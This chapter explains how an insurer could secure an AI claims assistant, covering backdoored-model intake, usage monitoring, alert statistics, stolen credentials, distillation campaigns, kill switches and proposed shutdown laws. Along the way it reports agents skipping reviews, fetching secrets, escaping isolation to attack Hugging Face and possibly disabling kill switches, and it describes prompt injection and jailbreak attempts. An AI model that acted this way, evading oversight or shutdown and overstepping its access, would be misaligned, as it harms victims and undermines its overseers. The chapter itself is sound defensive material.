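The developers' reasoning might be good enough for a weekend project. Malicious models are rare, and a well-known publisher has a reputation to protect and probably takes some care over its training data. But the insurer's server handles customers' claims, and people who want to defraud insurers have an obvious reason to tamper with a model that sorts invoices.

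### An intake procedure for the insurer's classifier

Smith and Ingram advise organisations to check hashes or signatures, rely on reputable platforms, look for malicious code and backdoors with specialised tools, test models in isolation and switch on safe loading. For the classifier, the insurer could turn this advice into eight steps:

1. Find out who made the model, which earlier model it came from and what data the author used. If scanners have flagged the earlier model, or nobody can identify it, look for another classifier.
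2. Download one exact commit to a disposable machine that has no credentials and no route to the insurer's network. Take the safetensors file and the settings, and leave behind any Python code from the repository. Record the hash.
3. If the author offers only a pickle file, convert it to safetensors on the disposable machine with the restricted loader. If the loader refuses the file, choose another model or have a specialist review the blocked functions. Record a new hash for the converted file.
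4. Scan everything. After an alarm, a specialist should check what the flagged function would actually do. A clean result doesn't replace the remaining steps.
5. Cut the machine off from the internet, load the model with the safe settings on, and run it on sample documents. Some attacks start only when the model is in use. Log every file it opens, every program it starts and every connection it attempts, and reject the model if any of these has no innocent explanation.
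6. Test the classifier on several hundred of the insurer's own documents with known labels. Then change details that should make no difference, such as the date, the sender's name, the logo or the footer, and look for labels that change.
7. Run a second classifier from an unrelated source on the same documents, and have a person examine the disagreements.
8. Record who approved the model and when, and copy the approved file to the insurer's own storage. The live servers load only that copy.

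Steps 2 to 5 should stop most malicious code. Steps 6 and 7 are much weaker protection against a backdoor, because the insurer has to guess the trigger, so it should also limit the harm a wrong label can cause. The classifier's live server needs no internet access or payment credential. The payment tool already checks the policy's cover, but a forged invoice for a covered loss could still get through. For documents that lead to a payment, the insurer could keep the second classifier running and send any disagreement to a claims handler, so that an attacker would need a trigger that works on two unrelated models.

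## Monitoring who uses the system and how

Suppose the insurer's claims handlers can also use the assistant to look up the policies behind the claims it passes to them. One night, someone uses a handler's account to request 900 policy summaries. The requests are all polite and the summaries accurate. The handler has permission to open any household policy, so the access controls allow every request. Only the pattern of use is unusual, because this handler normally opens about 40 policies a day, during office hours.

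Access-pattern monitoring means checking the records of who uses the system and how for this kind of oddity. Other kinds of monitoring would have missed the 900 summaries. A content filter checks the text of each message, and the text was harmless. People who monitor output quality look for wrong answers, and these were right. Uptime monitoring measures whether and how quickly the system responds, and it responded all night. But access-pattern monitoring would miss a policyholder who uploads one doctored invoice on a weekday afternoon, because that person looks like any other customer.

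### What practitioners told NIST

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report also known as AI 800-4, divide monitoring into six categories:

- **Functionality:** does the system still work as intended?
- **Operational:** does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure?
- **Human factors:** how do people interact with the system, and is it transparent to them?
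- **Security:** where is the system open to attack and misuse?
- **Compliance:** does it follow the relevant laws, standards and rules?
- **Large-scale impacts:** what wider effects does it have on people?

Monitoring access patterns is mainly a security measure, but the same records can also show what the system costs to run and whether anyone is breaking its usage rules.

The report is based on three online workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. About 200 experts from outside government attended the workshops, as did staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks into categories and noted the gaps, obstacles and open questions they raised. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. The report is a well-organised list of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how common each problem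 is.

Participants complained about scattered logs. In the insurer's case, a single claim for a burst pipe leaves records in the serving software, the retrieval index, the guardrail company's service, the model supplier's machines and the payment tool. Each may use a different clock and a different name for the customer, so an investigator has to reconstruct the events by hand.

They also wanted standards. Many were unsure what to monitor and how, and one said it was unclear what to do after finding an anomaly. An insurer that collects alerts without deciding who reads them also lacks a plan for responding.

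Employees who have an approved AI tool may still put some questions to an AI service through a personal account, and the insurer's logs don't include those conversations. The insurer can look for connections to well-known AI services from company laptops, but not from employees' own phones.

### A useful log record

AWS recommends an audit trail that records the model version, the prompt, the response and information about the user. For an agent, the trail also needs to cover the data the agent retrieves and the tools it calls, because much of the harm an agent can do comes from these. The table shows invented entries that the insurer might record for the £380 plumber's invoice.

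| Field | Entry | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Trace number | 7f3a-0192 | Finds every record of this request |
| Time and place | 9 March, 14:02 UTC; home broadband, Leeds | Exposes a login from an unlikely place |
| Caller | Policyholder P-48213, password and phone code | Links this request to the account's others |
| Agent identity | claims-assistant, instance 3 | Separates the agent's actions from a person's |
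| Versions | Dated model name; system prompt 14; classifier 7c1e90b | Shows which requests a faulty version handled |
| Data retrieved | Policy P-48213, clauses 4.1 and 4.3 | Lists whose data a thief has seen |
| Tools called | Payment of £380, completed | Identifies money to recover |
| Guardrail decisions | Input passed; cover check passed; output passed | Reveals attempts that failed |
| Cost | 6,200 tokens, £0.03 | Exposes unusual spending |
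| Text | Keyed fingerprint; the text is in a separate store | Proves that nobody has altered the text |

The trace number links most of the scattered logs. The serving software creates it when a request arrives and passes it to every other component, and each component writes it to its own log. If an outside supplier does not accept the insurer's number, the insurer records the number the supplier assigned to the call.

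The insurer should log refused and failed requests as well as successful ones, since an attacker may fail many times before succeeding. It should also send the records to a store that cannot be changed with the assistant's credentials, because anyone who takes over the assistant could otherwise erase the evidence.

### Separate identities for agents

Suppose a claims handler asks an agent to sort her backlog overnight, and the agent runs under her login. The next morning, the log shows her opening 300 files between midnight and two o'clock. An investigator cannot tell whether she, the agent, or someone with her stolen password opened them. The insurer also can't block the agent without blocking her. The agent has all her permissions, including many that the task doesn't need.

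An agent with its own identity has its own credential and narrower permissions. Each log entry then records both the agent and the person it is working for. A request should succeed only if both are allowed to make it, so that a junior employee can't use an agent with broader access to read files she isn't allowed to open.

The log has to show what started each task, such as a handler's instruction or a message from another tool, as well as which agent carried it out. In a hypothetical procurement case from ASD's ACSC and its partners, the attacker's actions all appeared in the log under the trusted agent's name, so a separate identity for the agent would not have been enough. If the log had also shown what started each task, an investigator could have seen that no employee had requested the contract changes.

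Rao and colleagues found that identifiers for AI agents are not yet standardised or mature. They mention a proposal by South and colleagues to give agents their own credentials by extending OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for letting one program use another on a person's behalf.

### Signals and their innocent explanations

Almost every sign of misuse also has an innocent explanation.

| Signal | Possible misuse | Innocent explanation |
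|---|---|---|
| High call rate | A script is using a stolen login | A storm has damaged hundreds of homes |
| High spending | An outsider is running the model at the insurer's expense | Customers are uploading longer documents |
| Odd time or place | Someone has stolen a password | A handler is working while abroad |
| Unusual data volume | Someone is copying customer records | An auditor is checking a year of claims |
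| Repeated refusals | Someone is trying one jailbreak after another | A filter misreads a customer's account of a burglary |
| New tool sequence | A prompt injection is steering the agent | An update has changed how the agent works |

The order of events often helps to distinguish an attack from harmless activity. Fifty refusals might only mean that a filter is too strict, but fifty refusals followed by a success on a reworded request look much more like an attack. For the claims assistant, the most worrying tool sequence is reading an uploaded document, changing the customer's bank details and then making a payment. Each step is routine, but a genuine customer rarely needs all three in one conversation.

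### Thresholds, baselines and anomaly scores

A fixed threshold applies one limit to everyone, such as an alert whenever an account opens more than 200 policies in a day. It is easy to understand and works from the first day. But it has to be high enough not to flag the busiest honest user, and a thief who guesses the limit can stay under it.

A per-user baseline compares each account with its own past. Suppose a handler has opened an average of 40 policies a day, with a standard deviation of 8, which measures how much her daily count varies. If her account opens 90 today, that is (90 − 40) / 8 = 6.25 standard deviations above her average. The insurer would get an alert, although 90 is far below the fixed threshold.

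New employees have no history of their own, so the insurer has to compare them with colleagues in the same job. A thief can also get around a baseline by opening a few more policies each week until the higher number counts as normal. The insurer therefore has good reason to keep the fixed threshold as well.

An anomaly score combines several signals into one number. A simple method is to estimate how rare each feature of a session is for this user and add up the logarithms. Suppose that 1 in 50 of a handler's sessions comes from abroad, 1 in 20 takes place at night and 1 in 1,000 includes a bulk export. A session with all three features scores

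log₁₀ 50 + log₁₀ 20 + log₁₀ 1,000 ≈ 1.7 + 1.3 + 3 = 6.

The three features are correlated, because a handler working from another time zone will often be awake at odd hours. Sessions with all three are therefore more common than the one in a million expected if the features were independent. More elaborate methods learn which features go together, but their scores are harder to explain to the person who has to act on the alert. All of these methods detect rare behaviour, most of which is harmless.

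### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a system receives a million requests a day, ten of which are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious requests and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of the others. It sounds excellent, but the share of alerts that are real is

(0.99 × 10) / (0.99 × 10 + 0.001 × 999,990) = 9.9 / 1,009.9 ≈ 1%.

About 1 alert in 100 is real. If an analyst needs ten minutes per alert, the day's alerts take 168 hours, or a full working day for 21 people. Catching all ten malicious requests would barely change the share of alerts that are real, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 9%.

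Anthropic claims a false-alarm rate just below 0.1% for its filters against attempts to copy its models, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, so assuming a rate of 0.1% is not pessimistic. False alarms can also cost honest users money. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some of the requests that these filters block, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

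One remedy is to run a second, more careful check on whatever the first one flags. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes such a design for filtering content. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and sends only those it flags to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. The first classifier can raise more false alarms because a flag alone doesn't lead to a refusal. In the example above, suppose the second check keeps 99% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones. That leaves about ten of each, so half of the remaining alerts are real.

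Another remedy is to count alerts by account. Suppose the million requests come from 50,000 accounts making 20 each, and one account makes all ten malicious requests. The table assumes false alarms occur independently.

| Rule for alerting an analyst | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged request | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| Accounts with at least 1 flagged request | 990 | 1 | 0.1% |
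| Accounts with at least 2 | 9.4 | 1 | 10% |
| Accounts with at least 3 | 0.06 | 1 | 95% |

Grouping alerts by account lowers the share that are real, because the ten malicious requests become a single alert while the false alarms are spread over so many accounts that their number barely falls. Requiring three alarms from the same account in a day raises the share. An honest account that makes 20 requests has about a one in 900,000 chance of triggering three false alarms in a day, so the analyst would see a false alert roughly once every 18 days.

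Real results would be less impressive. If a filter wrongly flags a message because of how a customer writes, it will probably flag her next message too, so false alarms cluster in the same accounts. An attacker can also defeat the rule by sending one malicious request from each of ten accounts. To catch that, the insurer has to group accounts by something they share, such as a payment card, a device or the wording of their messages.

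### Stolen credentials

Attackers who steal a company's access to a model can use it or sell it. Business Standard (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike has identified growing use of two techniques. In LLMjacking, the attacker runs models for their own purposes at the victim's expense. In cost harvesting, the attacker generates activity to increase the victim's bill.

Sysdig, the security company that coined the term LLMjacking, concluded within months that the practice was a growing market. Some attackers placed a reverse proxy, a server that passes requests on, in front of many stolen accounts. The proxy hid the stolen credentials, let the attackers manage all the accounts from one place, and could keep each account's use below a monitoring threshold. Other attackers tried to switch on models that the victim had never enabled. For a company with an AI bill of materials, that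 is an unusually clear signal, because there are few innocent reasons to call a model that isn't on the list.

The insurer's own log might not show the theft. Suppose the malicious version of LiteLLM had copied the insurer's key for the hosted model. The thief would call the supplier directly, bypassing the insurer's serving software, so the calls would appear only in the supplier's usage records. The insurer should compare those records with its own log every day. If the supplier recorded 90,000 calls and the insurer's log has only 62,000, the insurer has to explain the other 28,000.

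A spending limit at the supplier caps the loss from a stolen key, but an attacker could deliberately use up the whole allowance within hours and leave customers without an assistant. Using separate keys with separate limits for testing, internal use and the live service reduces that risk and lets the company identify which key was stolen.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they forbid competitors to distill those models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

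That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which an ordinary business customer could easily reach. The accounts stood out when Anthropic looked at them together. Those it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. More generally, Anthropic saw variations of one harmless-looking prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

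Banning accounts one at a time did little to stop the copying, because the operators replaced them. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying requests with requests from unrelated customers.

Anthropic attributed a later, larger campaign of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, peaking at nearly three million a day from over 3,500 accounts, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that all the accounts used the same fixed prompt to extract the model's reasoning, which let Anthropic treat them as one operation.

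Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing some of their own customers' live conversations to Claude and using the answers as training data. This method is much harder to recognise, because many of the requests would be written by ordinary people and look like ordinary use.

OpenAI found a similar campaign, which began in early July. The company reported on 30 September, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, that the operators had manipulated its models into reproducing protected reasoning, the internal record a model makes as it works through a task. They did not break any encryption or get into a database, so a conventional break-in alarm would have had nothing to detect.

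In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the amount of data copied by 90% to 99%. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic now bans some accounts within two hours of an operation starting, but cautions that nobody has audited the figures and that the attackers may have moved to other suppliers.

The accusations come from companies with a commercial interest in them, and Anthropic also used its February post to argue for export controls on chips. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that many people accuse the same American developers of training on others' data without permission. The accusations have some support from outside the industry. Exame reports that the FBI and two other US agencies named six Chinese companies, including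 all four above, in an alert of 8 September, though it is unclear how much of that alert rests on the laboratories' own evidence.

Few people would want to copy the insurer's assistant, but the insurer can use the same method to detect fraud. Suppose forty people buy policies in one month and each later claims about £480 for a burst pipe. Every claim is below the £500 limit, and no customer's activity looks unusual on its own. If the forty payments go to just two bank accounts, a person should review the claims. A shared invoice layout is weaker evidence, because honest customers of the same plumber would have it too.

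### Employee privacy and the limits of logging

A full record of what employees type into an assistant can reveal personal matters, such as when a handler asks it to explain a diagnosis or help her write a complaint about her manager. Managers might also use a log collected for security to rank staff by speed. Employees who expect this have a reason to use their personal accounts, which the insurer cannot monitor.

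Customers' privacy, by contrast, is a reason to keep more records. If the insurer didn't record which policies each handler opened, it couldn't tell the victims of the 900-policy theft that someone had seen their data. The case for recording every access to customer data in full is therefore strong, and much stronger than the case for keeping every question an employee asks.

Removing the text doesn't make a log anonymous. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers by examining metadata, the technical details attached to each request. Chan and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, warn that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could identify its user even if the agent's identifier does not. Tamkin and colleagues, who built Anthropic's Clio tool for studying conversations in aggregate, describe a trade-off between privacy and detail.

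AWS wants audit trails that nobody can alter and that contain all prompts, responses and system actions. Followed literally, this would leave the insurer with a permanent copy of everything its employees and customers ever typed, which would itself be worth stealing. A more private arrangement would separate the text from the rest of the record:

- The permanent log holds the fields in the table above, with a pseudonym for each employee and customer. In place of the text, it holds a keyed fingerprint, a hash that only someone with a secret key can calculate.
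- The text goes into a separate store, and the insurer deletes it after 30 days unless an investigation needs it.
- An analyst who wants to read the text or learn the name behind a pseudonym has to give a reason and get a colleague's approval. The system logs that request as well.
- The insurer tells employees what it records and does not use the records to judge their performance.

The fingerprint lets an investigator check that nobody has altered a stored message, and the insurer can delete the message without changing the permanent log. The drawback of the 30-day limit is that if a fraud comes to light after three months, the insurer will know which policies the account opened and which payments it received, but will no longer have the messages that led the assistant to pay.

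## Administrator kill switches

An administrator kill switch lets an authorised person immediately stop an AI system or one part of it. Suppose the insurer's monitoring shows that the claims assistant keeps paying burst-pipe claims, all into the same two bank accounts. Someone has to stop the payments before anyone knows the cause.

A circuit breaker stops or limits a system automatically. The insurer could have one that pauses the payment tool whenever it pays out £5,000 within ten minutes. A circuit breaker reacts faster than a person, but only to values that someone thought to measure. An administrator can use a kill switch without knowing the cause of a problem, whereas a rollback, which restores an earlier version, helps only if a recent change caused it.

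Some governments are also considering a legal power to order a developer to shut down its model. The insurer could not use that power, and a shutdown order would cut off its access to the model, much as customers of Claude Fable 5 lost access when US export controls took the model offline in June 2026.

Sellers sometimes use "kill switch" to include automatic circuit breakers. An administrator can trigger Trust3 AI's "kill switch" by hand, but it can also act automatically when an agent's security score falls too low, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*.

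### What each level stops

An administrator can stop anything from one conversation to every use of a model. The table shows how this would affect the insurer, whose claims handlers use the same hosted model to look up policies.

| Level | What the switch cuts | What keeps running | What the insurer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | One conversation | All other conversations, including a new one by the same person | One half-finished claim |
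| Agent | Everything one agent does under its own identity | Other agents and the staff | The agent's unfinished work |
| Credential | Every program that uses one key or login | Programs with other keys | Every harmless use of that key |
| Tool | One kind of action, such as payments | Chat, document sorting and policy lookups | Instant payments |
| Feature | The customer chat | The handlers' policy lookups and the rest of the website | The chat, so customers have to phone |
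| Model | All calls to the hosted model | The document classifier, the policy database and the human handlers | Everything that needs the model |

For the two bank accounts, the payment tool is the right thing to switch off. Ending single sessions would be too slow if the fraudsters can open new ones, and stopping the model would cut off thousands of honest customers who only want to ask a question. With the tool off, customers can still report a burst pipe, and a person makes the payment later. If the assistant were revealing other people's policies, which doesn't require the payment tool, the insurer would have to stop the whole chat.

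A kill switch that revokes credentials can stop more than the administrator intended. If the customer chat, the handlers' lookups and the test copy all use one key for the hosted model, revoking it stops all three. Giving each system its own key avoids this and also limits the loss if a key is stolen.

### A switch the model cannot reach

Telling an agent to stop is the simplest way to stop it but also the least reliable, because the instruction is just more text for the model to interpret. The model may not receive it until the current step ends, and an attacker may have hidden an instruction to carry on. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the related concern that agents able to escape their bounds might also turn off a kill switch. The best defence is to put the switch in one of the three places where the agent's credentials don't work.

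A gateway is a server through which all of an agent's calls to models and tools pass. An administrator can make it refuse every call from one agent or every call to one tool. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told IT Brew that he also recommends using a gateway to inspect agents' calls. A gateway has no effect on a program that bypasses it, such as a thief's script that uses a stolen key to call the model supplier directly.

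Disabling the agent in the identity system, which issues and checks logins, affects its access to every tool that relies on that system, whether or not the call passes through the gateway. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital security company, advises companies to list their agents, give each workload an identity and revoke its access through the cloud platform's existing controls. This works only if the agent has its own identity instead of sharing a claims handler's login.

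The third place for a kill switch is the network. Blocking all traffic from a machine cuts off even software nobody knew was there, but it also cuts off every harmless program on the machine. The agent can still damage files stored on that machine, because it doesn't need a network connection to reach them.

### Jobs and access tokens that outlive the switch

If the insurer's administrator turns off the chat, the payments may continue even after the chat window disappears from the website. The assistant might already have queued 60 payments for a separate program to process. Many servers also restart a program automatically when it stops, as a precaution against crashes.

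A less visible problem is that an agent's access token can keep working after an administrator disables the agent's login. An access token is a temporary credential that the identity system issues to a program when it logs in, unrelated to the text tokens that language models process. With a common type, each tool checks only the token's signature and expiry time, without checking with the identity system that the token is still valid. If the administrator disables the agent's login at 12:12 and its token expires at 13:12, the payment tool will keep accepting the token for an hour.

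One remedy is for the identity system to issue passes that last five minutes, but the agent then has to keep renewing them and stops working if the identity system goes down. Alternatively, the payment tool can check every pass with the identity system, which adds a short delay to each payment. The gateway can also reject the pass, but this works only if the tool accepts no calls from elsewhere. Sherlock also recommends credentials that expire, so that agents don't "operate in perpetuity".

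A careful stop of the claims assistant would therefore take several steps, which a single button should start in this order:

1. The gateway refuses all new calls from the assistant.
2. The identity system disables the assistant's login, and the tools reject its existing passes.
3. The software freezes the queue of waiting jobs, stops the running ones and prevents automatic restarts.
4. It saves the logs and the state of each unfinished job before anyone deletes or repairs anything.
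5. Someone watches for any further action under the assistant's identity.

Step 3 can lead a handler to pay the same customer twice if the software stops a payment after the bank has sent the money but before the claims system has recorded it. The payment tool should therefore finish or cancel the payment in progress before it refuses new ones.

### How many actions a delay allows

Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a minute. The monitoring staff need 6 minutes to notice that something is wrong, someone needs 4 minutes to decide, and the switch needs 2 minutes to take effect. The agent completes 20 × 12 = 240 actions in those 12 minutes. If its access token stays valid for another hour and nothing else blocks it, it can complete 20 × 60 = 1,200 more.

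| Arrangement | Actions before the agent stops |
|---|---|
| The switch also ends the access token | 240 |
| The token stays valid for an hour | 1,440 |
| The token stays valid for an hour, but people notice or decide 3 minutes sooner | 1,380 |
| The token stays valid for 5 minutes | 340 |

Shortening the token's lifetime prevents 1,100 actions, while cutting the decision from 4 minutes to 1 prevents only 60. After the token fix, people account for 10 of the remaining 12 minutes, so a faster switch makes little difference.

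If one action in ten is a payment of £500, the agent pays out £1,000 a minute. The insurer loses £12,000 in the 12 minutes, or £72,000 if the token remains valid. The circuit breaker set at £5,000 would have paused the payments after 5 minutes, before anyone noticed a problem. An attacker who knew the threshold could stay just below it and take almost £5,000 every ten minutes, and the insurer would then depend on a person to notice and press the switch.

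### Who may press it, and what customers get instead

Four minutes is a short time to find a senior manager, especially at night. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should control the kill switch when AI is part of enterprise software. The insurer can decide for its own system. If the AI is a feature of purchased software, the vendor may have the only real switch, and the customer can only revoke the access it granted and phone the vendor. The contract should state whom to phone at night and how quickly they must act.

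The insurer could let any duty analyst stop a session, an agent or the payment tool without approval, and with no penalty for an honest mistake. Stopping the chat or the model would need a manager's approval, but the analyst could go ahead if no manager answered within five minutes. Restarting should be harder than stopping and require two people to agree, because people under pressure to restore service may restart before they have found the cause. The switch needs its own strong login, since otherwise someone who steals an administrator's password could use the switch to take the insurer offline.

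Administrators are more willing to use a kill switch if they know what will happen to customers. Suppose an insurer's assistant settles 400 claims a day and a human handler needs 15 minutes for each. Replacing the assistant for one day takes 100 hours of work, or about 13 people. If the insurer has only five handlers to spare, it needs a smaller fallback service, such as a web form that collects claims and marks the urgent ones, so that someone whose kitchen is flooding can still reach a person quickly.

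A second hosted model is a poor fallback when a doctored invoice is manipulating the assistant, because the same invoice may affect the replacement. A different model helps when the fault is in the first model or its supplier.

### Drills

An organisation should test its kill switch before relying on it. The insurer could practise with a harmless test agent that writes a numbered line to a file every three seconds. The agent has a queued job, a second copy on another server and a newly issued access token. The organiser starts the drill without warning the duty analyst and records when the analyst raises the alarm, decides to stop the agent and presses the switch.

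The last number in the file shows the full effect of the delay. If the analyst pressed the switch at 14:12 and new lines were still arriving at 14:50, the insurer has found a copy or a token that the switch did not disable. The drill should also cover the fallback service, with a few employees acting as customers, and then the restart. The other agents should keep working throughout.

The insurer should run the first drill on the test copy. It then has to try the live switch as well, perhaps on a quiet Sunday morning, because the live system may have jobs and keys that the copy lacks. It should repeat the drill every few months and whenever it adds a tool or changes its login system.

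### CrowdStrike's switch and its rivals

The Indian Express reports that CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, launched the AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. It is part of Falcon Guardian, which finds and monitors the AI agents inside a company. Falcon Guardian works through a sensor, a program that customers install on their laptops, servers and other machines.

In its announcement, CrowdStrike claims that the switch stops the running agent, prevents it from starting again on a chosen machine or group of machines, and cuts off its access to the company network. An authorised administrator triggers the stop, and the product records every action in an audit trail.

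CrowdStrike advertises the ability to terminate an agent "at its root, where it runs", but at launch the switch stopped agents only at the gateway, with the endpoint to follow "soon". DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch* also describes endpoint termination as planned next. Until it is available, an agent on an employee's laptop might lose its connections but keep running, and could presumably still change local files.

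A buyer should also ask which agents the switch can reach. The sensor lists known and unapproved agents on Windows and macOS, according to SC Media's *CrowdStrike unveils Falcon Guardian to secure AI agents* (2026). The insurer would need to check whether it also covers Linux, which many servers use. An agent inside bought software runs on the vendor's machines, where the insurer can't install a sensor. The block on restarting applies only to the machines the administrator selects, so a forgotten copy of the agent on another server could keep running.

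TechRadar lists six companies besides CrowdStrike with some way of blocking an agent, including Microsoft, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, although CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, told CNBC that companies building agents "never had the off button, and now they do". Straiker, another of the six, lets users suspend an agent, revoke its access to particular tools or data, or take it offline.

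JetStream Security, another of the six, claims it can stop one agent without affecting the others. According to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*, each agent has its own access rights and an accountable human owner, so the switch can revoke exactly those rights and restore them later. JetStream also markets the resulting record as proof for regulators, since the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems can be stopped.

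These descriptions come from the makers. Neither CrowdStrike's announcement nor the report on JetStream includes a test of how long a stop takes or how often it misses something, so a buyer would have to measure both in a drill.

### The nine days of the Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that an operator can take days to notice a problem. According to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and 700 of them carried out the attack.

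According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and only then moved to contain them. It told the public the next day.

The attack was contained nine days after it began, so a kill switch that worked two minutes faster would have made no difference. Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but only OpenAI could shut the agents down, and for four days after the disclosure it did not connect them with the attack. A company that runs agents should therefore give outsiders a phone number or address for reporting suspicious activity, and be able to search its logs quickly for the agent responsible.

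### Is a kill switch worth having?

A company that invests in a kill switch assumes that harm grows while the system runs, that someone will notice it in time, that the switch will stop every copy of the system, and that stopping will do less damage than continuing. Critics have disputed most of these assumptions.

Harm grows with time when an agent makes one fraudulent payment after another, but some harm is complete almost at once. If an agent deletes the policy database with a single command, or a thief copies every password on a server in a few seconds, a kill switch can only prevent further harm. For these actions, the insurer needs a check beforehand, such as a person's approval.

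Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, doubts that people will notice in time. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, he compares a kill switch to a brake, which is useful only if the driver knows when to press it. The hard part, he says, is "knowing which one to stop, in time, and proving afterward what it did". Miller offers some evidence for this in *Cyber security*, an opinion piece. His company, HelmGuard, monitored its own agents and found that they had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and, in one case, tried to fetch secrets from live systems. These incidents all happened 50 to 100 steps into a task. At 20 actions a minute, an agent gets that far in 2.5 to 5 minutes, before the staff in the example above would have noticed anything.

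Parnes is right that a switch is useless without detection, and the nine days in July support him, but someone must also be able to act on what is detected. If money is disappearing and the insurer can't tell which of eight agents is responsible, it can turn off the payment tool for all eight while it investigates. This disrupts more work than stopping one agent, but the insurer only needs to know what the harm is.

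Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal kill switch for all AI is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. He recommends that companies instead control their own agents and keep other people's out. A company's switch can reach every copy of an agent only if the company knows where the copies are. The insurer's list should include scheduled jobs, test servers and agents that employees have installed on their laptops, and a drill will probably reveal some that the list omits.

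An executive at the data analytics company ThoughtSpot argues in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* that large organisations run thousands of connected models, agents and outside services, so shutting them all down because one agent misbehaves would do more damage than the agent. He would rather revoke that agent's credentials, keys and access to particular data, and keep the rest of the business running.

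This is a good argument against having only one big switch, but his alternative is also a kill switch, at the agent and credential levels. He also argues that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented this year's incidents, which he blames on bad configuration and poor network monitoring. That may well be true, but people use a kill switch to limit an incident they failed to prevent.

Whether stopping is the lesser harm depends on the level and on what the system does. Turning off the insurer's payment tool for half an hour delays about eight of the day's 400 claims, while half an hour of fraudulent payments costs £30,000, so the analyst should press the button even when the alarm is probably false. Turning off the model would interrupt every customer and handler, so it requires stronger evidence. A hospital that uses AI to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations might do better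 to keep a faulty system running, with a pharmacist reviewing every result, until a replacement is ready.

### Proposed powers to shut down models

Legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed a different kind of kill switch, for use on a model at its developer or in a data centre. In the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The insurer's revenue would fall far below the threshold, but its model supplier might meet it.

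Under the bill, these companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, suspend individual accounts, end all users' access and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident", such as unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage, or a system's interference with an instruction to shut it down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order, and the government would have no direct means of doing so. Disobeying could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime.

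Lieu argues that June's export controls prove the need for the bill, because the government had to improvise with a trade measure and had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. The bill therefore directs the secretary to consider requiring smaller steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or moving dependent services to a backup. A company under an order would have to notify users only "to the extent practicable", so the insurer might first learn of the order when its assistant stopped working.

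Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a reaction to OpenAI's 21 July disclosure of the Hugging Face incident, but the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July. It is unclear whether the bill would have applied to that incident, because it excludes events during "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were being evaluated when they attacked another company's live systems.

The bill was still under consideration in mid-September, when the House was about to break until after the midterm elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In the Senate, John Kennedy tried on 16 September to fast-track his own AI Emergency Button Act, which would let companies decide whether to press the switch. That procedure requires every senator's consent, and Rand Paul objected. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI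 ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul instead proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a further delay.

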